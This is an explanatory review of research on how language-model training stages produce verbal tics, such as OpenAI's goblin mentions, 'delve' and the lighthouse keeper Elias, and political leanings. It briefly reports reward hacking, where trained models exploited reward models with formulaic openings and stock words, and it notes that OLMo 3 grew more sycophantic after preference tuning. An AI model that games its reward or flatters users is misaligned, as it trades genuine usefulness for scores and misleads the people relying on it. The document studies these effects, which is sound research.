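Verbal habits are easier to trace than brand preferences because researchers can count a word in a model's answers and then search the training data for it. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) defines a verbal tic as an expression that keeps recurring with little connection to what the context needs. For example, "goblin" is usually a tic in an explanation of a software bug, but not in a fantasy story. Rewards seem to have strengthened many of the tics that researchers have traced. SFT also introduced or spread some of them, and few studies have separated the two effects.

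### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) is the fullest public account of a tic in a leading model. After the company released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly familiar in conversation, and OpenAI began checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins and asked colleagues to include those words in the check. They found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175 percent since the launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52 percent. The increase didn't seem alarming at the time, but mentions of the creatures became much more common with GPT-5.4.

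OpenAI then found that the goblin mentions clustered in conversations where users had chosen the "Nerdy" personality, which added a system prompt telling the model to be playful and to enjoy the strangeness of the world. Nerdy accounted for 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of its goblin mentions. Nerdy responses therefore had, on average, about 78 times as many goblin mentions as other responses (66.7/2.5 divided by 33.3/97.5).

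Training may not explain all of that difference. The prompt itself encouraged whimsy, and people who choose a nerdy assistant may talk more about fantasy games. OpenAI therefore compared outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. In 76.2 percent of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the outputs with those words higher. A reward with no such preference would do so in about half of them by chance. OpenAI doesn't give the number of datasets or the size of the score difference, so we can't tell how strongly the reward favored these words.

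That reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy prompt, but goblins also became more common in other conversations. OpenAI tracked mentions during training with and without the prompt, and both rates rose by nearly the same proportion. For example, if mentions rose from 3 to 9 per hundred Nerdy responses, they might have risen from 3 to 9 per ten thousand ordinary ones. The same parameters produce both kinds of response, so a change that makes goblins more likely in one can easily make them more likely in the other.

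OpenAI measured the two rates rising together, but it inferred that the habit had spread from Nerdy training. The rates would also rise together if something else in training favoured goblins in every condition. OpenAI doesn't report retraining the model without the Nerdy reward, which would test this. Still, its explanation is much more specific than those in most studies of verbal tics, because it identifies a reward that favours these words and applies in the condition where they are most common.

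OpenAI also describes a feedback loop. Playful outputs earn higher rewards, and some of them mention goblins, so the model mentions goblins more often. Developers then use some of the model's outputs as SFT examples, including some that mention goblins. OpenAI found many examples that mention goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.5's SFT data, along with suspiciously many that mention raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. It doesn't say how many came from rewarded outputs or how much they contributed to the habit. The mechanism is plausible, since Bhalla and colleagues taught a model similar habits by altering a small share of its training data.

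OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking fell. They would have fallen a lot even if the model itself hadn't changed. Based on the figures above, they would have dropped by about 66 percent if all the Nerdy responses had become ordinary ones.

GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned the creatures even more often than GPT-5.4 did when that personality was not in use. Its training had begun before OpenAI found the cause, so removing the personality from the product came too late to clean up the data. GPT-5.5's training may also have still included the Nerdy reward, which would make it hard to tell whether SFT or the reward contributed more to the habit.

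OpenAI has since removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. For GPT-5.5 it relied on an instruction in Codex, its coding tool. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, the instruction forbids talk of goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless it is "absolutely and unambiguously relevant". Filtering out the words may not remove the habit completely, because a model can pick up a taste from another model's outputs even when those outputs never mention it.

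### Do human raters like "delve"?

A popular explanation for "delve" is that it came from the people who compared answers for preference tuning. *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (Juzek and Ward, 2024) searched 26.7 million biomedical abstracts for words that had become much more common between 2020 and 2024 without an obvious reason, and kept the ones that ChatGPT-3.5 also used more than human authors did. This left 21 words, including "delve", "intricate" and "underscores". "Delves" had risen from 0.21 to 14.38 uses per million words.

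These words were far less common in Wikipedia, news text and scientific preprints than in ChatGPT's abstracts, so ordinary pretraining text doesn't explain them well. Some commentators had suggested that "delve" came from the English of raters in countries such as Nigeria. Juzek and Ward found no sign of this in a collection of texts from different varieties of English. But the collection has only about a million words for most varieties, which is too few to measure the frequency of a word that people use about once per million.

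*Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) directly compares the base and Instruct versions of Llama 3.2 3B by having each continue 9,853 abstracts from 2020, given only the first half of each. The Instruct model used "underscore" 124.9 times per million words, compared with 4.3 for the base model. "Nuanced" rose from 0.6 to 51.4, an increase of more than 8,000 percent, although the base model used the word only about once in its entire output.

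Llama Instruct used 814 words significantly more often than the base model did, and it used 813 of those significantly more often than the human authors had. So training after the base model clearly caused much of the overuse in Llama. But Llama Instruct had gone through both SFT and DPO. Juzek and Ward attribute the change mainly to human feedback because they knew of no evidence that instruction tuning causes overuse. That is a weak reason to rule out SFT, given how much it changes other habits. Comparing checkpoints from each training stage of OLMo 3 or Tulu 3 would be a better test, and they suggest OLMo for future work.

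They also tested whether people prefer these words. They had Llama write many abstracts from the same notes, then chose 30 pairs of similar length in which one abstract had many of the words Instruct favours and the other had few. They recruited 400 people from countries in the Global South, where AI companies often hire raters. Of the 4,039 ratings left after they excluded inattentive participants, 52.4 percent favoured the abstract with more of the words.

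This evidence is weaker than it looks. The main test treats every rating as independent, although each person rated up to 20 pairs and each pair received more than 100 ratings. A second analysis allowed for differences between people and between pairs, but it tested whether the preference differed from zero instead of from 50 percent. Its standard error works out to about 1.6 points, so the true figure could plausibly be from 49 to 55 percent.

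Even a small preference could have a noticeable effect after training. In the Bradley–Terry model, a 52.4 percent chance of winning corresponds to a reward difference of about 0.096. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the ideal result of preference tuning multiplies the odds of the wordier abstract over the plainer one by $e^{0.96}$, or about 2.6. The effect on any single word would be smaller, because the abstracts differed in several words. Even a factor of 2.6 is well short of the 29-fold rise in "underscore", though a lower $\beta$ would increase the effect.

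The experiment also didn't test "delve", because Juzek and Ward removed every abstract that contained one of the best-known AI words. In their earlier study, which did include it, 201 people in India compared abstracts with and without the 21 words, and about 58 percent of ratings were against abstracts whose first sentence contained "delve". By then the word was notorious as a sign of ChatGPT, so raters a few years earlier may have reacted differently. Forcing ChatGPT to include particular words may also have made those abstracts worse. Human feedback remains a plausible cause of "delve", but neither experiment shows that raters liked the word.

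### When a reward model creates a habit

A stronger test is to train a model on a reward and see which habits become more common. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, did this with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a chat model that had already been post-trained. They trained one copy to reply as a counsellor, using a reward model based on psychologists' preferences. The share of its replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60 percent. They trained another copy to write short stories, using a reward model based on readers' preferences. After 200 training steps, almost all of its stories contained "galactic", whatever the prompt.

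In a second set of runs, a language model regularly checked the outputs for habits that the reward seemed to encourage and wrote penalties for them. The opening "Okay" spread in these runs too, until a penalty covered it. The runs differed mainly in their reward, so comparing them gives much better evidence of cause than comparing finished models. The comparison shows that a reward model can turn a rare opening into a default within one stage, without any new SFT examples. The repeated patterns also spread to the model's written reasoning, which the reward model didn't score, much as the goblins spread beyond the Nerdy prompt.

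Few verbal tics have been traced through every stage of a normal training pipeline. One exception is the sentence pattern "not X, but Y", which often rejects an idea nobody has proposed. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) suggests that RLHF is probably the decisive cause, but acknowledges that it infers this without comparing base and tuned models. Peng, Jing and colleagues (2026) made that comparison for the Mandarin version in *Not X, but When*, using 12 checkpoints from five open model families.

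The pattern became more common from the base model to the SFT checkpoint in all five families. It rose again at DPO in Tulu 3 and OLMo 2, the two families with DPO checkpoints. Part of the first rise may come from base models learning to write a proper answer. The second rise is consistent with the preference data, in which chosen answers were 14.7 percent more likely than rejected ones to contain the pattern for Tulu 3 and 26.5 percent more likely for OLMo 2.

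Peng and colleagues also edited answers to see what evaluators reward. When the correction wasn't needed, three of five reward models preferred "not X, but Y" to "Y, not X" in 68 to 77 percent of comparisons, excluding ties. One of the other two preferred "Y, not X". Two language models acting as judges also favoured "not X, but Y", and their preference was about as strong when the context gave no reason to mention X as when it did. Training on such scores would encourage the pattern whether or not it was useful.

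However, ten of the 12 open checkpoints used the pattern at most about half as often as human writers. Five commercial models used it 2.5 to 9.2 times as often as the human writers. SFT and DPO can both increase the habit, but the open models don't reproduce the overuse that people complain about. Commercial developers may use stronger rewards or train on more text written by earlier chatbots. Peng and colleagues call their evidence observational and propose retraining models on edited preference pairs to find the cause.

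### Elias and the lighthouse

Many models, when asked for a story, write about a lighthouse keeper called Elias. For *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories by giving four models five simple requests, such as "Write a story", 1,000 times each. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4-Mini and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model that reasons before answering. They used another language model to extract the names, settings and professions, and a statistical cut-off to find the most common ones. At least one of 11 words appeared in 88.3 percent of the stories. "Lighthouse" appeared in 51.2 percent and "Elias" in 26.5 percent.

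To look for a source, they trained a classifier to recognise fiction and ran it on OLMo 3's training data. It found 78,958 stories in the post-training data, of which 3,053 contained at least one of the 11 words. The list includes ordinary words such as "baker" and "mayor", so most of these 3,053 stories may not have been about Elias or a lighthouse. The table shows how often four of the words occurred per million words of text.

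| Word | Fiction in pretraining data | Stories in post-training data | Stories written by OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elara | 1.2 | 108 | 6,626 |
| Elias | 4.0 | 52.7 | 893 |
| Mara | 8.7 | 21.7 | 85 |
| Lighthouse | 4.6 | 10.1 | 1,959 |

The three names have the same order of frequency in OLMo's stories as in the post-training data, and the opposite order in the pretraining fiction. This suggests that post-training influenced which name became the favourite. The differences are also larger in OLMo's stories. Elara was about twice as common as Elias in the post-training stories but more than seven times as common in OLMo's. Raising the post-training frequencies to a power of about 2.7 would roughly reproduce the gaps between all three names. Typicality bias in preference tuning would cause this kind of sharpening, but three names are too few to establish that it did.

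The lighthouse is harder to explain. It was only about twice as common in the post-training stories as in pretraining fiction, yet OLMo used it almost 200 times as often as the post-training stories did. Hamilton and Mimno conclude that frequency in the data can't explain the habit. They suggest, but haven't tested, that training may steer models away from copyrighted characters and adult content, both common in the post-training stories, which would leave bland stories like those about lighthouses.

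Another possibility is that the comparison mixes different kinds of request. Much of the post-training fiction is fan fiction, which usually answers a specific request, whereas the test prompts gave no topic. If the training examples for requests without a topic often feature lighthouses, a model could reproduce that pattern without exaggerating it. Counting the words only in answers to such requests would test this.

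The 11 words appeared in 3.0 percent of the stories in the SFT data, 8.0 percent in the DPO data and 10.9 percent in the reinforcement learning data. This rise doesn't show that the later stages taught the habit. For DPO, Hamilton and Mimno counted only the chosen answers. If the rejected stories use the words just as often, the pairs may do little to encourage them. In reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own answers, so it doesn't learn to copy a story stored in the dataset as it would in SFT. Hamilton and Mimno found a likely source for some of the names, but they didn't confirm it by retraining the model without the 3,053 stories.

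### Different models, different names

The four models were more alike in their use of lighthouses than in their choice of names. Gemini strongly favoured Elias, GPT-5.4-Mini favoured Mara and OLMo favoured Elara. Claude rarely used any of these names, but 56 percent of its stories were titled "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, studied names in 44,782 stories written by 20 models in English, Spanish, French or German. Each story had to include five pictured objects. In one condition, the prompt listed the model's 20 most common names and banned them. The table shows the most common name before and after the ban, with the number of characters who had it in about 200 stories.

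| Model | Favourite name | Favourite after the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Elias (75) | Zorion and Thalric (19 each) |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | Elara (74) | Zog (30) |
| Gemma 3 27B | Tiber (68) | Hemlock (44) |
| Ministral 3 14B | Elias (30) | Veyra (42) |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | Mira (19) | Rowan (6) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Abenteurer (4) | Zorvath (78) |

Banning a model's favourite names leads it to adopt new favourites, an effect Mozo Quesada and colleagues compare to squeezing a balloon. The most striking case is Llama, which gave characters proper names in only 12 percent of its stories before the ban. The ban drew attention to names, and Llama then used Zorvath 78 times and Zephyrine 73 times.

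For most models, though, the ban did reduce repetition. Across the other 19, the chance that two random characters shared a name fell from about 7.3 percent to 1.6 percent. But the names also became stranger. The share of characters in English stories whose names appear in official records of real names fell from 52 to 20 percent. A vaguer instruction to avoid clichéd names didn't help at all.

Fine-tuning a model to avoid overused words and phrases had a similar result. The study included a version of Gemma 3 27B that other researchers had trained this way. It was about half as likely to repeat a name as the ordinary version, and Elara dropped out of its top three. But Tiber remained the most common name, and Flora moved into third place from outside the top three. Removing the data behind one favourite may therefore leave a model with a different favourite, unless its answers also become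 more varied overall.

### Punctuation, bold text and length

The evidence on em dashes is thinner than their reputation suggests. In *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026) had 12 chat models write essays and counted the em dashes. GPT-4.1 used 10.62 per thousand words, Claude Opus 4.6 used 9.09, and two Llama models used none. Eight published essays by people averaged 3.23 and ranged from 0.33 to 17.12, so even GPT-4.1's rate is within the human range.

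Freeburg proposes that models learn to mark breaks with dashes from pretraining text in Markdown, and that later training strengthens or weakens the habit. Markdown is a simple notation for headings, lists and bold type. The only comparison across training stages used Llama 3.1 8B. The base model produced four em dashes in 8,186 words, and the Instruct model produced none in 9,241. Headings, lists and bold type also fell, from 28 instances to 5. Post-training therefore seems to have weakened both habits in Llama, though four dashes are weak evidence.

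No such comparison exists for a model whose use of dashes grew. But Freeburg cites a 2024 post in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged that the company had adjusted ChatGPT's em dashes in response to user preference. GPT-5.4, a later model, used only 1.43 em dashes per thousand words. At least some of this habit may therefore result from a deliberate choice, which searching the training data would not reveal.

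The link between em dashes and Markdown varies between models. When Freeburg told models to write plain prose without Markdown, Claude Opus 4.6 almost stopped using em dashes, but GPT-4.1's rate fell only from 10.62 to 9.10. The result for Claude fits Bhalla and colleagues' finding that formatting habits tend to decrease together.

The best evidence on bold text and length comes from tests of reward models. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) treats a preference for either as a known bias of these models. But the direction of the length bias varies between models. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports tests on mathematics answers in which an older reward model favoured wordy answers, while newer ones sometimes overcorrected and penalised them.

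Chosen answers tend to be longer than rejected ones in OLMo 3's unfiltered pairs, and *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports that this is common in preference data. Answers also grow longer when a judge scores them against written criteria. In one such set-up, about 90 percent of the weight went to criteria that check whether an answer includes something. A longer answer has more chances to meet these criteria, so the model can learn to write long answers even if nobody prefers them.

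### How SFT and rewards feed each other

The goblin loop can make a small bias grow from one model to the next. Suppose 0.1 percent of answers mention a goblin, and the reward for such answers is 0.1 higher. With $\beta$ at 0.1, ideal training would multiply the odds of a goblin by $e$, or about 2.7, so the rate would rise to 0.27 percent. If the next model's SFT data consists of this model's answers, it starts at 0.27 percent, and the same reward takes it to 0.73 percent. A third model would reach about 2 percent. If models weren't trained on earlier models' answers, each would start at 0.1 percent and stop at 0.27 percent.

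The KL penalty doesn't prevent this, because it only limits how far a model moves from its own SFT checkpoint, and each round of reused answers moves that checkpoint. Real SFT data also includes text from people and other models, which would slow the growth. But the other models may have the same habit, especially if similar judges scored their answers, so the loop can include models from several companies.

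The loop can also weaken a habit. For example, Parikh found that OLMo 3.1 32B used "serendipity" less often after the later stages than after SFT. If developers trained a new model on the final model's answers, its training data would contain the word less often than if they had used the SFT checkpoint's answers.

Because of this loop, a comparison of GPT-5.5's checkpoints might well show goblins first appearing at SFT, even though a reward had made them common in earlier models.

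## When does a model acquire its opinions?

Chat models tend to give left-of-centre answers to political questions. It is hard to tell which stage causes this, partly because training can change both which side a model takes and how often it takes one. SFT quickly changes how often a model takes sides. Its political leaning is often visible in the base model, though later training can reverse it.

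Early studies seemed to show that models acquire their opinions during tuning. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Santurkar and colleagues found that OpenAI's newer tuned models moved towards the opinions of liberal, well-educated Americans. In *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024), Rozado gave political tests to chat models and base models. Most chat models landed left of centre and the base models near the centre, but the base models' answers were often incoherent. A base model may look moderate without really answering the questions, because random answers also average out near the centre. The base models that Liu and colleagues questioned nearly always picked the first option.

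### SFT changes how often a model takes sides

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked models' opinions throughout training. They fine-tuned two Llama 3 and two Qwen3 base models separately on each of two public datasets. WildChat contains real conversations between people and a chatbot, and Alpaca contains task-like requests with answers by an older OpenAI model. At regular intervals, they asked each model 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics such as immigration, abortion and the death penalty. They collected five answers to every question, and GPT-4o classified each as supporting the topic, opposing it or neutral.

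They describe the changes with two numbers. Drift magnitude is the change in a stance's share of the answers between two checkpoints:

$$M_s = v_{\text{after}}(s) - v_{\text{before}}(s)$$

Here $s$ is support, neutral or oppose, and $v(s)$ is the average probability that GPT-4o gives to that label. Drift time is the fraction of training steps before $v(s)$ comes within the margin of error of its highest or lowest point. For Llama 3 3B trained on WildChat, neutral answers about immigration had a drift magnitude of 0.38 and a drift time of 0.09, which means their average probability rose by 38 percentage points, nearly all of it in the first tenth of training.

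The change may have been even faster, because the researchers saved a WildChat checkpoint only every 500 steps out of about 6,000, and the first one falls at roughly 0.09. But each step used 128 conversations, so the model had already trained on about 64,000 by then.

The table shows how the two datasets changed Llama 3 3B's answers on three topics, in percentage points.

| Topic | WildChat: support | WildChat: neutral | WildChat: oppose | Alpaca: support | Alpaca: neutral | Alpaca: oppose |
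|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | −12 | +38 | −26 | +15 | +1 | −15 |
| Abortion | −30 | +73 | −43 | +15 | +10 | −25 |
| Death penalty | −17 | +48 | −31 | −7 | +4 | +4 |

Training on WildChat made both supporting and opposing answers less common. The new answers often begin by saying that an AI has no personal opinions, and such answers are labeled neutral. GPT-3.5 wrote many replies of this kind, and about 63 percent of the WildChat conversations related to the test questions were neutral. SFT seems mainly to have taught the model GPT-3.5's habit of declining to take sides.

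Training on Alpaca had smaller effects, mostly towards support. Bhatia and colleagues link this to synthetic datasets tending to be too agreeable. But agreeableness alone should also have increased support for the death penalty. Instead, that support fell slightly in all four models, while support for abortion rose by 14 to 16 points. This pattern looks more like a liberal leaning, which may have come from the model that wrote Alpaca's answers.

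### Why ordinary preference data changed less

Bhatia and colleagues then continued training on UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, two popular sets of preference pairs. They compared PPO, a reinforcement learning method that uses a separate reward model and a KL penalty, with DPO and its variant SimPO, which doesn't need a frozen copy of the starting model. They conclude that all three methods caused little or no change in opinions.

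Some of the changes they measured are larger than that suggests. With UltraFeedback, SimPO raised support for action on climate change by 27 points and reduced neutral answers by 24. SFT on WildChat had raised neutral answers on the same topic by 25 points, so SimPO reversed nearly all of that increase. DPO's changes were smaller, at most 13 points on the three topics for which the researchers give UltraFeedback figures.

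They attribute the generally small effects to a small "value gap" in the data. They had GPT-4o classify the chosen and rejected answers and found that the two answers in most pairs expressed nearly the same stance, so the pairs don't obviously favor any position on immigration. DPO pushes a model along the differences between the two answers, so it should do little to change an opinion that both express. A small gap doesn't guarantee a small effect, though, since OLMo 3 became more sycophantic after DPO on pairs that looked neutral.

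To test the explanation, the researchers made pairs of answers with a large gap in stance. For each of 9,453 requests, a Qwen model wrote one answer in favour of a position and one against it. In one version of the data the supporting answer was always chosen, and in the other it was always rejected. The table shows how many percentage points the chosen stance gained in Llama 3 3B after SFT on WildChat.

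| Method | Immigration: support chosen | Immigration: oppose chosen | Abortion: support chosen | Abortion: oppose chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0 | +8 | −1 | +1 |
| DPO | +53 | +46 | +84 | +90 |
| SimPO | +15 | +2 | +43 | 0 |

DPO can overwrite opinions that SFT has set. Bhatia and colleagues say that it strengthens stances the model already favours and only partly shifts the others, but the abortion result doesn't fit that description. Opposition gained 90 points, so it must have started at 10 percent or less and ended at 90 percent or more.

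The description fits SimPO better. Training towards support raised it by 24 to 43 points on abortion, climate change, economic policy, gender and work, but training towards opposition raised opposition by at most 2 points on any of them. Both versions of the data contained the same answers, so the difference suggests that the apparently neutral model still leaned towards support. If so, SFT on WildChat had hidden the leaning without removing it, and a little preference training revealed it.

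The table makes the three methods look easier to compare than they are. Bhatia and colleagues followed common practice for each method, so DPO's learning rate was 20 times that of PPO and SimPO. Some of DPO's greater effect may therefore come from larger steps rather than its loss function. The strength of the KL penalty also matters, since PPO changed opinions more when the researchers weakened it.

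PPO's small effect also depended on the earlier SFT data. After SFT on Alpaca, training with PPO towards opposition raised opposition to immigration by 37 points, compared with 26 for DPO. *Value Drifts* gives identical figures for Llama and Qwen on every topic in this condition, so one set is probably a misprint. Even if only one set is correct, it shows that PPO doesn't always preserve the opinions a model has after SFT.

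The stance labels are less reliable on some topics than on others. When the chosen answers opposed racism, DPO raised the share of answers labelled as opposing it by 15 points and the share labelled as supporting it by 18. GPT-4o may have labelled support for measures against racism as support for racism. The researchers checked 100 labels by hand, only about nine per topic, and found them consistent with human judgement.

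### Mixing two groups' opinions

WildChat and Alpaca differ in many ways besides the opinions they contain. Liu and colleagues isolated the opinions by using the same questions and changing only whose answers the model learned. They compared pairs of groups in American opinion polls: Democrats and Republicans, people with more and less education, and evangelical Protestants and everyone else. For each pair, they kept the questions on which the two groups' most common answers fell on opposite sides of the scale. They wrote 25 versions of each training question and made eleven datasets, in which the first group's answer appeared in 0 to 100 percent of the examples, in steps of 10.

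Three base models then went through five training paths, from SFT alone to SFT followed by DPO and GRPO in either order. The agreement score shows which group the finished model sided with:

$$\text{Agr} = \frac{n_1}{n_1+n_2}$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of questions on which the model gave the first and second group's most common answer. The amplification score is the distance by which agreement overshoots the share $p$ of the first group's answers in the data. It equals $\text{Agr}-p$ when $p$ is above one half and $p-\text{Agr}$ when it is below. Suppose 70 percent of the examples have the Democratic answer. If the model then gives the Democratic answer to 72 questions, the Republican answer to 18 and some other answer to 10, its agreement score is 0.8 and its amplification score is 0.1, or 10 points.

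The following table averages the amplification scores over the three base models and the three pairs of groups.

| Training path | Questions covered in training | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | +15.4 | −5.0 |
| SFT, then DPO | +16.5 | −6.6 |
| SFT, then GRPO | +8.9 | −7.7 |
| SFT, then DPO, then GRPO | +4.4 | −10.3 |
| SFT, then GRPO, then DPO | +12.9 | −8.8 |

On questions covered in training, the models favoured the majority view more strongly than their training data did. They also moved towards that view on new questions, though by less than its share of the data, so they had learned something more general than a list of answers.

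The exaggeration after SFT may arise because the researchers recorded only the model's most probable answer. If 70 percent of the answers in the data were Democratic and a model learned to give that answer with exactly 70 percent probability, it would count as choosing it every time and get an amplification score of 30 points. So SFT's score of 15 points doesn't show that the model leans more strongly than its data.

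Liu and colleagues repeated the analysis with full probabilities, and the exaggeration shrank most for SFT but did not disappear. The second measure can also give too high a score, because it compares the model with the poll results instead of the training data. Suppose 55 percent of Democrats and 45 percent of Republicans choose the first of two options in the poll, but 70 percent of the answers in a Democratic training dataset do. A model that matches the dataset exactly gives that option a 70 percent probability, which is 25 points from the Republicans and 15 from the Democrats. The difference of 10 points equals the full gap between the two groups, so the model scores 1, the maximum.

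A user whose chatbot always gives its most probable answer will encounter the exaggeration whatever its cause. Written reasoning largely removed it. Models that learned to reason before answering chose each group's preferred option roughly in proportion to that group's share of the data.

### When can later training overwrite an opinion?

Liu and colleagues next tried to reverse opinions that a model already had. They used SFT to make eleven versions of Llama 3.1 8B, ranging from fully Republican to almost fully Democratic on the covered questions. A second round of SFT on a roughly balanced dataset made all eleven neutral. DPO on balanced data left them close to their starting positions, and the most partisan versions became neutral only when a clear majority of the DPO data favoured the other party.

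The loss functions predict this difference. If a share $p$ of the examples give opinion A and the rest give opinion B, the SFT loss is lowest when the model's odds of A over B are $p/(1-p)$. The starting model doesn't appear in that result. For DPO, if a share $p$ of the comparisons prefer A to B, the loss is lowest when

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

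With balanced data, the last factor is 1 and the model's odds don't change. With $\beta$ at 0.1, as in these experiments, a 60 percent majority for opinion A multiplies the odds of A by about 58. That would take a model from giving A 50 percent of the time to 98 percent, but from 1 percent to only 37 percent. If A wins every comparison, the factor has no upper limit. In practice, training stops well before reaching these values, which may be why the most partisan models needed more opposing data than the formula suggests.

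The formula also explains why the two studies got different results. Bhatia and colleagues found that DPO could reverse an opinion almost completely when all the pairs favoured the same side, while Liu and colleagues found that it preserved opinions when the pairs were balanced. In ordinary preference data, the chosen and rejected answers mostly express the same stance, so DPO has little effect on it, as with balanced pairs. The claim that SFT sets a model's opinions and later stages rarely change them therefore depends partly on which datasets are popular. A developer who used pairs that more often favoured one side could get a different result.

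Adding GRPO made opinions harder to reverse. When SFT and DPO used the same mixture, 4 of the 11 versions of Llama, 5 of Qwen3 and 8 of OLMo 2 stayed partisan whatever mixture the final GRPO stage used. The likely reason is again that the models' sampled answers were nearly all the same.

Even a successful reversal may not last. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned models that had already finished three stages of training on the other party's answers. Models that had been Democratic from the first stage switched on 28 percent of the questions where they had sided with the Democrats, compared with 83 percent for models that had started Republican and become Democratic later. This weakness did not show up when prompts argued for the other party's answer, so a developer might not notice it before training the model again.

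Opinions can also spread to other models through unrelated data. The researchers had partisan versions of Llama 3.1 8B, the teachers, answer 5,000 questions from each of three datasets, on common sense, general knowledge and grade-school mathematics. They then fine-tuned smaller models, the students, on those answers. When teachers favoured opposite groups, their students' opinions differed in the same direction as the teachers' did. This happened with every dataset and all three student models, two of which came from other model families. By contrast, in most experiments with number sequences, a preference passed only weakly between different base models.

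Both studies used much simpler training than a commercial model receives. Bhatia and colleagues used ordinary datasets but ran each method on its own after SFT, so they can't show how the order of later stages matters. Liu and colleagues varied the order, but their small datasets consisted entirely of opinion questions. They report that models still exaggerated the majority when general task data was mixed in, though the datasets remained far smaller than OLMo 3's.

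### Changing values in OLMo 3

Checkpoints from a full training pipeline can show whether preference tuning changes a model's opinions. Sun, Conmy and Engels, in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, studied OLMo 3 7B Instruct at each stage. According to *where do llm values come from*, a longer account of the work, they used 43,960 requests, each involving an implicit choice between two values, such as intellectual property rights or luxury. A judge model scored how strongly each answer favoured each value. They then treated every request as a match between its two values and ranked all 265 values with the Bradley–Terry model.

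The ranking changed most during the second round of SFT and during DPO, less during the first round of SFT, and least during reinforcement learning. The first round of SFT had still removed most of the variety in the model's answers. Values related to safety rose during SFT, which included examples meant to teach the model to refuse harmful requests, and fell again during DPO. The researchers could predict much of DPO's effect from the data alone, using the difference between the model's internal activity on the chosen and rejected answers to predict which values would rise. The correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.741.

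Most of the change came from the model refusing less often, according to the project summary from MATS, the research programme that hosted the work. A refusal counts as favouring caution over whatever the user asked for, so a general change in refusals shifts many values at once. The result is good evidence that OLMo 3's preference data made it more compliant, but weaker evidence that DPO changed its opinions on contested political questions. It may therefore conflict less than it seems to with the small effect of preference tuning in *Value Drifts*.

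Two further experiments show that the chosen answers don't fully determine the effect of DPO. When the researchers swapped the chosen and rejected answers in 16,000 of OLMo 3's pairs, the model's values changed more than they did with the original labels, and they shifted towards safety instead. The SFT checkpoint already favoured safety, so strengthening its existing values may have been easier than reversing them.

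The SFT checkpoint became less safe even after training on pairs in which the chosen answer was the safer of the two. The account suggests that even the chosen answers were much less safe than what the model would have written itself. A developer who only checks that the chosen answer is the better one in each pair could miss this problem.

### What pretraining contributes

The experiments by Bhatia and Liu do not show how much pretraining contributes to a model's opinions. Bhatia and colleagues questioned the base models only as a baseline for measuring later changes. Those changes do show that the base models had opinions. For example, Llama 3 3B lost 30 points of support and 43 points of opposition on abortion, so the base model must have taken a side in at least 73 percent of its answers on the topic.

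In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) looked for the source of such leanings in the training data. They had two language models classify samples of English documents as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. The table gives their results for OLMo 3.

| Training data | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one |
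|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.8 |
| Midtraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.7 |
| SFT | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.3 |
| DPO | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.5 |

Political text is rarer in the later datasets but much more one-sided. The true imbalance may be greater, because the classifier missed more left-leaning documents than right-leaning ones in both of the researchers' tests. The DPO figure is harder to interpret than the others because it doesn't show whether chosen answers lean further left than rejected ones, which is the difference a model would learn from DPO.

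Ceron and colleagues then asked the models whether they agreed with 239 statements from European voting guides, in 72 wordings each, and grouped the results into eight policy issues. The OLMo 3 base model already leaned the same way as the tuned checkpoints, for example towards more social welfare and environmental protection. On two of the eight issues, its leaning was too weak to distinguish from chance. Later training changed the strength of the leanings but not their direction.

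The models' opinions closely matched those in their training data. Across the eight issues, the correlation was 0.92 between the OLMo 3 base model and its pretraining data, and 0.96 between the SFT checkpoint and its SFT data. But these correlations can't show which dataset produced the opinions, because all the datasets expressed similar opinions. On average, different developers' pretraining datasets correlated with one another at 0.96. Any dataset that correlates that strongly with OLMo 3's pretraining data must correlate with the base model at 0.77 or more, even if the model never trained on it.

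The pretraining data for Pythia, one of the other models, dates from 2020, before ChatGPT. It contained about 2.6 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one, so the imbalance didn't begin with chatbot text. Pythia itself showed no significant leaning on four of the eight issues, and the correlation between its leanings and those of its data was 0.66, with an interval from −0.09 to 0.93. Pythia gave many invalid answers, so these results could reflect either weaker opinions or a weaker ability to answer.

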